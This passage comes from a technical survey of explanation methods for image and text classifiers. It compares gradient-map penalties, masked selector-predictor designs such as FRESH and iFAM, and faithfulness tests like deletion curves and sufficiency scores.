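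Selected pictures show little about how common this is. A test on Hard-ImageNet, which has 15 classes of photographs whose backgrounds help identify the class, measures behaviour directly. When grey covered the object, an ordinary network still named the class correctly 82.4% of the time. Training with GALS lowered this to 80.9% and another penalty on the map lowered it to 77.6%, so neither did much to stop the networks from relying on the background. Training on the difference maps lowered it to 50.1%, still far above the 7% expected from guessing, but also lowered accuracy on intact pictures from 95.8% to 91.4%.

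Setpal and Liu suspect that the older penalties did poorly because their maps can be shifted freely, but that can't be the whole explanation. On a two-class dataset of birds, where they say the older maps don't have this flaw, their method still beat GALS by 73.3% to 54.5% after a change of background. Their loss also alters the cross-entropy itself, whereas the older penalties add a second term that competes with it.

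### Using log-probabilities instead

Supporters of explanation penalties can reply that this is an argument against penalizing logit gradients, and that a penalty can use log-probabilities instead. Adding g doesn't change any probability, so it doesn't change the gradient of any log-probability either. Ross and colleagues' penalty already used log-probabilities. At x1 = 1 in the example, the squared gradient in their penalty is about 2.3 for x1 and 0 for x2, whatever g is. The only way to lower the value for x1 is to change how the probabilities depend on x1.

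The reply succeeds against the shift, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which works with log-probabilities, describes logit gradients as the more common choice. Some evidence suggests that the choice also affects the quality of maps. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) averages the gradients of the class probability along a path of images. Switching to the logit lowered the method's score on a removal test in all nine combinations of dataset and network. The suggested cause is unstable gradients, not shifted logits, so this result only weakly supports the reply.

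Log-probabilities also have problems. Srinivas and Fleuret note that their gradients are close to zero when a network is very confident, so noise can easily dominate the map. A rapid oscillation can also alter the gradient while hardly affecting the loss. For example, adding ε · sin(m·x) to the loss, with ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 10.

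### A gradient covers only small changes

The ripple works because a gradient describes only tiny changes. The same limitation, familiar from the score min(x, 1), can hide the very feature that decides a prediction. Take a two-class model whose log-odds, the difference between its two logits, are

10 · tanh[10 · (x1 − 0.5)]

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so this model's log-odds change sharply around x1 = 0.5 and very little elsewhere. At x1 = 1 the log-odds are almost 10, and the model is practically certain of the first class. The gradient there is about 0.02, so a gradient map barely highlights x1. But setting x1 to 0 changes the log-odds to almost −10 and reverses the prediction.

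Unlike the shift, this gap exists with both logits and log-probabilities. With the weight of 1,000 that Ross and colleagues used, their penalty on x1 would be about 0.33, which is enough to influence training. But training can remove the penalty by making the step steeper. If the inner 10 becomes 20, the gradient at x1 = 1 falls below 0.00001 and the penalty nearly vanishes, although the model depends on x1 as completely as before. The neighbourhood penalty of Ghitu and colleagues would detect the step if its radius were large enough.

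Full-sized networks can also have misleading maps and nearly normal accuracy. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned networks to produce such maps. One of their penalties lowered the Grad-CAM scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest. On DenseNet121, it met their criterion for success for 98.3% of 10,000 test images, while accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 73.1%. When they removed pixels in the order the original map ranked them, the outputs of the old and new networks fell almost identically, which suggests that both networks used much the same evidence. Removing pixels in the new map's order lowered the output less than removing them in a random order.

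### Why ordinary gradient maps look meaningful

If the gradient of a logit can be almost anything, it is puzzling that gradient maps from ordinary networks so often pick out the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also contain an implicit model of the images themselves. One can read them as

p(x, c) = exp S(c) / Z

where p(x, c) is the probability density of image x together with class c, and Z is a constant that makes the total equal to one. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax for the probability of a class given the image. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of S(c) is the gradient of log p(x | c), and it points towards more typical images of class c. Adding g to every logit changes how common each image is under this model, but not which class it probably belongs to.

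Their hypothesis is that gradient maps look meaningful when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test it, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an extra term called score matching, which minimises

½ · E ‖∇ log p_model(x) − ∇ log p_data(x)‖²

where E is the average over real images. The true density is unknown, but an identity replaces it with terms that involve only the network's own derivatives. A second network had a term that made the match worse, a third had a penalty on the size of the gradient, and a fourth had ordinary training.

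They first checked whether the densities had changed as intended. They generated images by following the gradient of a logit from random inputs, then used an independent classifier to identify the class of each image. The classifier recognised the intended class in 72.8% of the images from the score-matched network, 59.5% from the ordinary one and 16.4% from the one with the worse match.

Next, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients with the mean colour and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell least in the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks, and most in the network with the worse match. This may have been only because the first two cope better with missing pixels, so they used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to remove for the ordinary network. The ordinary network stayed more accurate when the maps came from the score-matched and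 gradient-penalised networks than when it used its own.

That result fits the hypothesis and makes it harder to treat a gradient map as a description of one particular model. However, score matching reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. The simple gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images, with 80.1% accuracy, even though it was not designed to model images. Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why ordinary training should bring the implicit density close to the real one, although they suggest that the training algorithm itself may favour small gradients. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

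### What gradients highlight in trained networks

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the useful ones. They made two versions of each image, one keeping a fixed share of the pixels with the largest gradients and the other keeping the same share with the smallest, and set the rest to zero. They trained a new network on each version and subtracted the accuracy of the smallest-gradient network from that of the largest-gradient network. A positive difference means that the gradients ranked the pixels sensibly, and a random ranking would give zero on average.

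The difference was positive for a small network trained on photographs of house numbers, but mostly no better than random for one trained on pictures of clothing. For larger convolutional networks on two sets of photographs, it was negative whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest.

The results were much better after adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to raise its loss as much as possible within a small limit on the size of the change. These networks' gradients ranked pixels reasonably well on all four datasets, and raising the limit widened the difference.

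Retraining measures how useful the pixels are to a new network, not how much the old network relied on them. Shah and colleagues therefore designed a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information about the class. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost no predictions, so the networks clearly relied on the digit. But the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. After adversarial training, the maps highlighted only the digit.

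When the digit was always in the top block, the maps of ordinary networks were correct too. Shah and colleagues' explanation is feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. They prove that this can happen in a simplified setting with a very wide network with one hidden layer. Each input has d blocks, and one of the first d/2 carries the label. One classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large in all of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the others. With ten blocks, the map highlights five, although only one contains the evidence.

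No one had tried to make these maps misleading. Shah and colleagues report that their findings also hold for gradients of the loss, so switching to log-probabilities does not help. BlockMNIST is the clearest case of a map that changes while the evidence stays the same, if a network relies on a pattern when removing it changes the prediction. Adversarial training may still have made the networks less sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes in the pattern.

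### Why adversarial training helps

Shah and colleagues left open how adversarial training prevents feature leakage. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a partial answer in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Realistic images occupy a thin region of the space of possible pixel values. A small change can keep an image in this region, such as thickening the stroke of a digit, or move it out, such as adding static. They prove that, for very small random changes, a network's gradients point along the region to the extent that the network is less sensitive to changes that leave the region than to changes that stay within it.

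Training for robustness discourages sensitivity in every direction. But the network must respond to some realistic changes to classify images, whereas it can ignore static without losing accuracy. In experiments with small photographs, moderate robustness training mostly reduced sensitivity to unrealistic changes. Stronger training reduced sensitivity to both realistic and unrealistic changes, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients looked less like real image structure. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robustness training works this way.

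They also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier highlight everything that carries information about the label. If the background carries such information in the training data, the gradients should highlight it too. Adversarial training might therefore make a gradient map more accurate without making the model any less likely to rely on a shortcut.

The effect of adversarial training on faithfulness is also in some doubt. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared plain gradient maps before and after adversarial training on three image datasets. Sparsity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.54 to 0.74, from 0.49 to 0.68 and from 0.51 to 0.53. Scores on a removal test, which measures faithfulness, hardly changed, going from 0.22 to 0.21, from 0.20 to 0.23 and staying at 0.13. In a study with 65 graduate students, however, average trust in the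 model's classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Whether training finds such models

An obvious objection is that the shifted logits and steep steps are contrived. Training won't necessarily produce a misleading model just because one can exist, and nothing in ordinary training favors adding an elaborate function to every logit.

Cross-entropy also does not discourage a shift that adds the same amount to every logit. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is P(k), minus 1 if k is the correct class. For the earlier probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with the first class correct, the slopes are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. They add up to zero, so the shift does not change the loss. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) adds that the loss has no curvature in this direction. A penalty on logit gradients may then be the only training term that affects the shift.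 The model can therefore use a shift to hide a useful shortcut without the increase in classification loss that giving up the shortcut would cause.

The usual penalty on the size of the weights can discourage a shift that changes the explanation but not the evidence, and the architecture may not allow a shift that satisfies the explanation penalty. If the intended evidence predicts the label as well as the shortcut does, a network can also switch to that evidence with little increase in training loss. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether training changes the evidence or only the explanation, and the answer may differ between penalties and datasets.

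Accuracy on familiar data doesn't show whether a penalty changed the model's evidence or only its explanation, because the model can stay accurate either way. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by measuring accuracy once the shortcut stops predicting the label, or by measuring how the output changes when the content of a region changes. Results so far are mixed. The penalised networks of Ross and colleagues recovered normal accuracy on Decoy MNIST, so their evidence had changed. On Hard-ImageNet, two map penalties left most of the reliance on the background intact, and some language models have satisfied an explanation penalty in only one layer.

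Checking the result with a second explanation method can catch some failures but miss others. When Heo and colleagues manipulated the Grad-CAM maps of DenseNet121, the maps from two other methods met the same criterion for successful manipulation in fewer than 4% of images. But if the methods all explain the same logit, a shift can make every explanation misleading. In the two-input example, any method based on the gradient of the first logit would highlight x2.

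## The case for restricting what the predictor can see

The main alternative to an explanation penalty is the design with a selector and a predictor, which withholds part of the input. The selector m reads the input x and returns a mask, with a 1 for each part it selects and a 0 for every other part. The predictor h then classifies what remains:

y = h(m(x) · x)

The dot multiplies the mask and the input part by part. If the input is (5, 2, 7) and the mask is (1, 0, 1), the predictor receives (5, 0, 7). It still receives (5, 0, 7) if the 2 becomes 2,000 and the mask stays the same. With the mask fixed, no change to an unselected part can alter the output, whatever the predictor's weights. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the literature accepts a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input.

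The condition about the mask matters because the selector reads the whole input, so a change to an unselected part can change the selection, which may change the output. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes a predictor that treats the absence of a feature as evidence of its value, a leak that a later section examines. The guarantee excludes the unselected parts, but it does not establish that the predictor uses all the selected ones. A mask that selects the whole input satisfies the guarantee but explains nothing, so these systems also need a way to keep the selection small.

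The constructions that make gradient maps misleading do not affect this guarantee. Adding the same function to every logit changes the predictor's gradients, but the map here is the mask, which does not come from those gradients. A steep step can keep a feature from showing up in a gradient map even though the predictor uses it, but a restricted predictor cannot use a value it never receives.

A penalty is one term in the loss, so training can trade it against accuracy. In an earlier example, a map with 70% of its score outside the tumour added 0.35 to the loss. If the shortcut behind that map lowers the cross-entropy by 0.5, keeping it still reduces the total loss. A larger λ can reverse this, but the same problem returns with a shortcut that lowers the cross-entropy by more. The penalty is also computed only on training images, so nothing enforces it on a new scan. The mask applies to every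 input the system classifies. Even the neighbourhood penalty of Ghitu and colleagues limits only changes up to a chosen size.

The separation also helps developers find faults. After a mistake, a developer can check whether the selector chose the wrong part of the input or the predictor drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. Jacovi and Goldberg, who are critical of these systems, list this among the intended uses.

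### Learning which words to select

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the system from which much of the later work on text starts. It reads a beer review and predicts the reviewer's rating of one aspect, such as appearance or smell. The training data contain ratings but no marks on the relevant words, so the selector learns only from a cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (selected words) + λ₂ · (switches)

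A switch is a place where the text passes from selected to unselected words or back. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. The penalty for selecting three neighbouring words in the middle of a review is then 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 7λ₁, while the penalty for three scattered words is 3λ₁ + 6λ₂ = 15λ₁, so the model is encouraged to select phrases.

The selector is hard to train because a word is either in or out, and gradients describe the effect of slight changes. Lei and colleagues therefore let the selector assign a probability p(z) to each possible mask z. The expected cost, Σ p(z) · cost(z), does change smoothly with the selector's weights θ, and its gradient is

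Σ cost(z) · ∂p(z)/∂θ = Σ p(z) · cost(z) · ∂ log p(z)/∂θ

where both sums run over all masks. The two sides are equal because the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so a few sampled masks are enough to estimate it. This technique is known as REINFORCE.

Suppose a text has one word, which the selector includes with probability p, and the cost is 0.1 with the word and 0.5 without it. The expected cost is 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p), so its true slope in p is −0.4. At p = 0.5, a sample that includes the word gives an estimate of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and a sample that omits it gives −0.5/0.5 = −1. The estimates average to the true slope, but the half of the samples that include the word push p in the wrong direction. The beer reviews average 145 words, which allows about 4 × 10⁴³ masks, and training covers only a tiny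 fraction of them.

The system worked well on these reviews. About 1,000 of them had each sentence labeled by aspect. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the system selected came from sentences on that aspect, compared with 80.6% for a model that ranked words by attention weights. For smell the figures were 95.1% and 88.4%, and for palate 80.2% and 65.3%. The system selected between 7% and 14% of the words. In a separate test on all aspects together, its rating errors were close to those of a predictor that saw the full text.

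The choice of training data partly explains this success. In the raw reviews, the ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, and Lei and colleagues picked less correlated reviews because the correlation could confuse the model. If beers that look good usually smell good too, words about smell predict the appearance rating, and a selector that chose them would do equally well on the training objective and still meet the guarantee.

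### Training the two parts separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided sampling altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the full texts, and use it only to score words, by gradients or attention weights.
2. From each text, keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the length.
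3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

The scores in the first step need not be faithful to the model that produced them. Misleading scores may produce a poor extract, but the final classifier can still use only that extract. FRESH's guarantee therefore holds even when the extract is chosen with gradient or attention scores, which are unreliable as explanations.

All the systems compared used BERT, a language model that was standard at the time. The table gives the macro F1 score for the better variant of each system. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and averages them over the classes. The brackets show the worst and best scores from several runs that differed only in their random starting point.

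| Task | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |

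On single sentences, the older method's scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 with identical settings. It also tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues had to limit its selections to the target length. FRESH scored within 0.01 of the full-text result on film reviews and on questions. It lost the most on single sentences, which average 17 words, so keeping 20% leaves only three or four words.

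Human readers who saw only FRESH's passages from the film reviews correctly identified the verdict in 92% of cases, but they also did so in 84% of cases with randomly chosen passages of the same length. Almost a third of a film review is often enough to reveal the verdict, whichever part of the review it comes from. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't show why the extractor chose a passage or how the classifier used it.

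### Why the mask must act on the input

It would be simpler to run a network once on the whole image and apply the mask to its last feature map. With f for the main network, g for the final classification layers and m′ for a reduced copy of the mask, the two options are

early masking: y = g(f(x · m))
late masking: y = g(f(x) · m′)

Late masking leaves traces of the background in the object's features, because earlier layers have already mixed them in. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers, called a token. Each layer mixes information from the other tokens into each token. If one layer makes a bird's token 80% bird and 20% water, deleting the water token afterwards leaves that 20% in place. Convolutional networks mix information more gradually. With filters three pixels wide, a cell depends on a square 3 pixels across after one layer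 and 21 pixels across after ten.

In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) traced this mixing by altering an image until a chosen cell of the last feature map was close to zero, then checking which pixels had changed. In a picture of a bear, some cells of a deep convolutional network depended on a small area such as an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In deep face recognition networks, cells at the top of the feature map depended on the centre of the face. This also undermines Grad-CAM, which displays each cell's score over the pixels directly beneath it.

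In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) measured how each kind of masking affects accuracy. They trained networks on photographs of 200 bird species and tested them on new photographs, then on the same birds pasted onto other backgrounds. Both kinds of masking used outlines from the same segmentation network, so they differed only in where the mask was applied. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a vision transformer and for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

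| Masking | Transformer, usual background | Transformer, new background | ConvNeXt, usual background | ConvNeXt, new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 68.4 | 89.6 | 76.2 |
| Late | 90.7 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 78.4 |
| Early | 91.4 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 87.0 |

On new backgrounds, late masking achieved less than a third of the gain from early masking in the transformer and about a fifth in ConvNeXt. Early masking also helped slightly on the usual backgrounds. In a smaller ConvNeXt, moving the mask from the last stage to the one before raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 77.2% to 81.2%, and masking the image itself raised accuracy to 88.0%.

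Text models have the same problem. Jain and colleagues point out that BERT's representation of a word may encode any other word in the text, which is why FRESH deletes the unselected words before passing the text to the final classifier. Some recent methods are less strict. *PatchGen* (2026), which aims to make image classifiers generalise better, applies a soft mask to patch representations, with weights between 0 and 1, so unselected patches can keep some influence.

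### Hard masks inside a transformer

A transformer can apply an early mask by blocking the exchange of information between tokens. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025), a first transformer reads the whole image and divides it into background and a few object parts. A second transformer classifies from the object parts alone. In each layer of the second, the weights that govern the mixing are

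softmax(QKᵀ / √D + M)

where QKᵀ / √D is a table of scores for every pair of tokens. The entry of M is −∞ if either token of a pair is unselected, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a selected token gives scores of 2 to another selected token and 1 to an unselected one. Without M, the softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With M, the second score becomes −∞, whose exponential is zero, and the weights are 1 and 0. This happens in every layer, so the unselected patches never enter the calculation.

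The system, called iFAM, also trains its discrete choice without the sampling that made Lei and colleagues' method unstable. It computes the prediction with the hard mask, but computes the gradients as if the mask were soft. The gradients are therefore approximate, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends on the mask used for the prediction. P2P, from *From Pixels to Perception* (2025), uses a related technique to select superpixels (small groups of similar neighbouring pixels). *Bowel Obstruction Detection and Localization on Abdominal CT with Deep Learning* (2026) applies it to medical scans.

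On the bird photographs with new backgrounds, iFAM reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for its first stage alone, which masks late, and 68.4% for an ordinary fine-tuned transformer. On the usual backgrounds it reached 90.1%, 1.5 points below the ordinary transformer. Replacing hard masks with soft ones lowered accuracy on new backgrounds only to 85.7%. On a task with cats and dogs, where most dogs in the training pictures are outdoors and most cats are indoors, the same change lowered accuracy in the worst group from 88.6% to 86.3%.

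iFAM's training includes terms that encourage the first stage, the selector, to find coherent object parts. A version without these terms, and with a single foreground region, reached only 80.2% on birds with new backgrounds and 79.1% in the worst group of cats and dogs, even though its guarantee was just as strong. A good part of iFAM's robustness therefore comes from assumptions about what objects look like, while the restriction ensures that the predictor cannot bypass the selection.

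People can also edit the selection. When iFAM divided the pictures of cats and dogs into eight parts, one part consistently covered indoor furnishings. Excluding that part without further training raised accuracy in the worst group from 78.8% to 81.7%. Removing a region from an ordinary heatmap would not change the prediction.

### Filling the hidden area with noise

A black area can itself look like an object, and images with large black areas differ from those a network normally processes. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, by Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), uses noise instead. A mask generator, a network of the kind common in image segmentation, produces a value M between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The classifier then receives

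M · x + (1 − M) · N

where N is random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image. The classifier also processes the original image, and training minimises the sum of five terms with equal weights. Two are the cross-entropies for the masked and the original image. A third, the consistency loss, is the mean squared difference between the classifier's internal representations of the two images. A fourth penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, to keep the mask smooth.

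The fifth term, a sparsity loss, controls how much the mask hides. Formby and colleagues use the KL divergence to compare the distribution of mask values with a target that has peaks near 0 and 1. Penalising the sum of the mask values would not be enough, because a mask of 0.3 everywhere has a low sum but only dims the picture. Without the sparsity loss, the masks came out almost uniformly white.

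They tested the method on two collections of photographs and three of medical images. The baseline is the same classifier trained in the ordinary way, and the figures are percentage accuracy.

| Task | Baseline | New model, original image | New model, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.5 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.2 | 69.8 | 68.0 |
| Lung CT | 72.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
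| Brain MRI | 88.2 | 87.1 | 86.0 |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |

The small drop in performance on ultrasound is partly misleading. These images have large black borders, and hiding the borders largely satisfies the sparsity loss, so the mask often keeps the central area of the scan.

Formby and colleagues suggest using the prediction from the original image to avoid the loss of accuracy, but the guarantee does not cover that prediction. When they put ImageNet objects on different backgrounds, accuracy was 60.0% with the mask, 57.3% without it and 57.2% for the baseline. The improvement appeared only with the mask. They also suggest comparing the two predictions and investigating any disagreement. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the object and the background may each be enough to identify the class.

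The masked prediction falls slightly short of the formal guarantee. At a pixel where M is 0.1, a tenth of the original brightness reaches the classifier. The noise's mean and standard deviation also come from the whole image, so darkening a hidden background darkens the noise. A strict guarantee needs a binary mask and a fill that does not depend on the hidden pixels.

### Lost accuracy, difficult training and scattered evidence

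Restriction lowers performance by widely varying amounts. FRESH and the noise masks lost between about half a point and nine points, while Lei and colleagues' system lost 20 points on the results of clinical trials. Some of the loss may be desirable, since a classifier that has been using the background should become less accurate on familiar data when the background is hidden. But a selector can also hide legitimate evidence that the predictor cannot recover, which is why Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deletion. iFAM also requires two networks, which increases the computation for a prediction by an estimated 30% when the object covers 30% of the picture.

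Training a selector together with a classifier remains difficult. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, tried it on microscope slides of tissue, which are so large that classifiers process them as thousands of tiles. Within two passes through the data, the area under the curve (AUC) fell by more than 15 points. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

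They then left a trained classifier unchanged and trained only a selector to find the fewest tiles that would reproduce its diagnosis. For one transformer-based classifier, this took 32% to 56% fewer tiles with the selector's ranking than with the ranking taken from the classifier itself. For other designs, the selector's ranking was only slightly better, or was worse. Training only the selector avoids the collapse, but the classifier still uses the whole slide, so there is no guarantee that its diagnosis relies only on the selected tiles.

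A small selection may also be unable to support the right answer. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a text classifier that judges each sentence of a document separately and keeps the most confident judgement. It nearly matched ordinary BERT on a fact-checking task (90.1% accuracy against 90.2%) but did much worse on film reviews (60.6% against 90.1%). Reviews mix praise and criticism, so the most confident judgement of a single sentence can contradict the review's overall verdict. On the development data, the classifier recognised 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones. When the training also used sentences that people had marked as relevant, accuracy rose to 85.8%. FRESH also did well on film reviews, but its scoring model reads the whole review before it selects 30% of the text.

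On a third task, every question was supposed to require at least two sentences of evidence, yet the classifier scored 66.8% with only one, close to the 67.7% BERT scored with the full passage. Glockner and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on this dataset does not show that a model combines evidence from several sentences. Testing an unrestricted model would not have shown this as directly.

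Evidence can be scattered in images too. Formby and colleagues warn that their method suits classes with distinct objects better than classes that differ in texture or diffuse patterns. *PatchGen* sets no fixed limit on the size of its selection, because a tumour can fill an entire tissue image. An accurate mask then selects the whole image, and the guarantee no longer excludes any part of it.

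## How to test whether highlighted regions drive predictions

Researchers can test whether a classifier depends on the region its explanation map highlights by changing that region and seeing how the output changes. Most tests of explanation maps are versions of this experiment. But removing part of an image means putting something else in its place, and the replacement also affects the output.

### Deletion and insertion curves

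A deletion test removes regions from the highest to the lowest score on the map and records the probability of the originally predicted class after each step. Suppose one map ranks the four regions of a brain scan A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, C, B, A.

| Regions removed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Order D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

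The deletion score is the area under this curve when the horizontal axis runs from 0 (nothing removed) to 1 (everything removed). Each step takes up a quarter of the axis, so its area is a quarter of the average of the probabilities before and after it:

A, B, C, D: (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.375

D, C, B, A: (0.875 + 0.825 + 0.6 + 0.25) / 4 ≈ 0.64

A lower score is better, because removing the regions that matter most should lower the probability early. Both curves begin at 0.9 and end at 0.1, so their scores differ only because the regions are removed in a different order.

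An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the highest-ranked regions first. A larger area under the curve is better. For the map that ranks A first, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. This is the table's last row read backwards, because restoring only A gives the same picture as removing D, C and B. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, omits deletion from the lowest rank upwards for this reason. The two tests match only if they use the same fill value. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow the usual practice of filling with zeros for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion, so the two scores may differ.

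Dembinsky and colleagues combine both directions in one score. At each of n steps they check whether the network still predicts the original class, once when removing the most relevant parts first (M) and once when removing the least relevant first (L). The score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

where L and M are 1 if the prediction survives and 0 if it doesn't. The cubed factor gives early steps the most weight. Suppose the prediction in the example changes once the probability falls below 0.5. For the map that ranks A first, L and M differ only at the second step, where the probability is 0.8 in one direction and 0.3 in the other. The score is (3/4)³, or about 0.42.

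Sometimes no single ranking gives the best selection of every size. Møller and colleagues point out that such a ranking exists only if the best set of n features is always contained in the best set of n + 1. Suppose region A alone gives a probability of 0.5, B or C alone gives 0.2, A with either of them gives 0.6, and B and C together give 0.9. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C. A ranking cannot represent evidence that works only in combination, so even the best possible map would lose some area on this scan.

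Møller and colleagues also train a second network to produce maps with the largest possible insertion area. They leave the classifier unchanged, so the score can rise only if the map's ranking better fits the classifier's responses to the fill. An explanation penalty changes the classifier too, so the score can also improve because the classifier now responds differently to the fill.

### Removing words from a text

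With text, researchers usually delete words or replace them with a marker for an unknown word. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) mask one word at a time, in the map's order of importance, until the predicted class changes. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of words masked by that point. The same procedure works for image regions. In the brain scan example, the prediction changes after two of the four regions are masked in one map's order and after three in the other's, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.25.

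The probability may not fall steadily as more words are masked. In an example from Crothers and colleagues, a classifier gives the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers this to 71.7%, but masking the next two words raises it to 94.8%, although only "words" is left. The prediction never changes, so the phrase receives the lowest possible score even though its map ranked the sensible words first.

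Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid waiting for a change of class. If r is the set of highlighted words in a text x,

comprehensiveness = P(y | x) − P(y | x without r)

sufficiency = P(y | x) − P(y | r)

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "moving", and either word is enough for a probability of 0.9. A map that highlights only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because that word alone preserves the prediction. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result, because "moving" preserves the prediction after "superb" is removed. Removing both words might lower the probability to 0.5, which would show that the model relies on them. The same happens with a scan that has identical markers in two corners. If removing one region has no effect, that therefore does not show that the model ignores it, unless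 removing it together with other regions also has no effect.

Ismail and colleagues averaged both scores over highlights covering 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and compared them with random highlights. On film reviews, keeping only random words lowered the probability by 0.294, far more than keeping the words with the largest gradients. On the fact-checking dataset, keeping only random words lowered it by 0.003, while keeping only the highlighted words lowered it by 0.012 after ordinary training and 0.011 after saliency guided training. The highlights therefore did worse than chance on this dataset, although all three drops were small enough to look excellent on their own.

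Another version of these scores keeps each word with a probability equal to its score on the map, instead of keeping or removing a fixed set. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this favours maps with higher average scores, because they keep more of the text. For example, two maps can rank the words of a four-word text identically but keep different amounts of it. A map with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 keeps 2.4 words on average, while a sharper map with the squares of those scores (0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09) keeps 1.64. The sharper map would probably look less sufficient simply because it keeps less text.

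Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score on a map to a power α, chosen so that all maps keep the same expected share of the words. Squaring the scores of the less sharp map makes the two identical. The correction matters for any training method that makes maps sharper, because sharpness alone can change the test's uncorrected score.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the choice of fill

Covering part of a photograph with a grey square removes what was there and also produces an image unlike any in the training data, so either could cause a change in the prediction. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on one network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the comparison with different fills for the deleted regions, including single colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The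 ranking of the methods changed with the fill, so a researcher could make a method look better by choosing a different fill.

Even for a linear model, the way a test changes the inputs can affect which feature ranks first. Suppose the score is 2·x1 + x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 5. Setting x1 to zero lowers the score by 2, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 5, so a test that replaces features with zero favours a map that ranks x2 first. Adding noise with a typical size of 0.5 to x1 changes the score by about 1, while adding it to x2 changes the score by about 0.5, so a test that adds noise favours a map that ranks x1 first.

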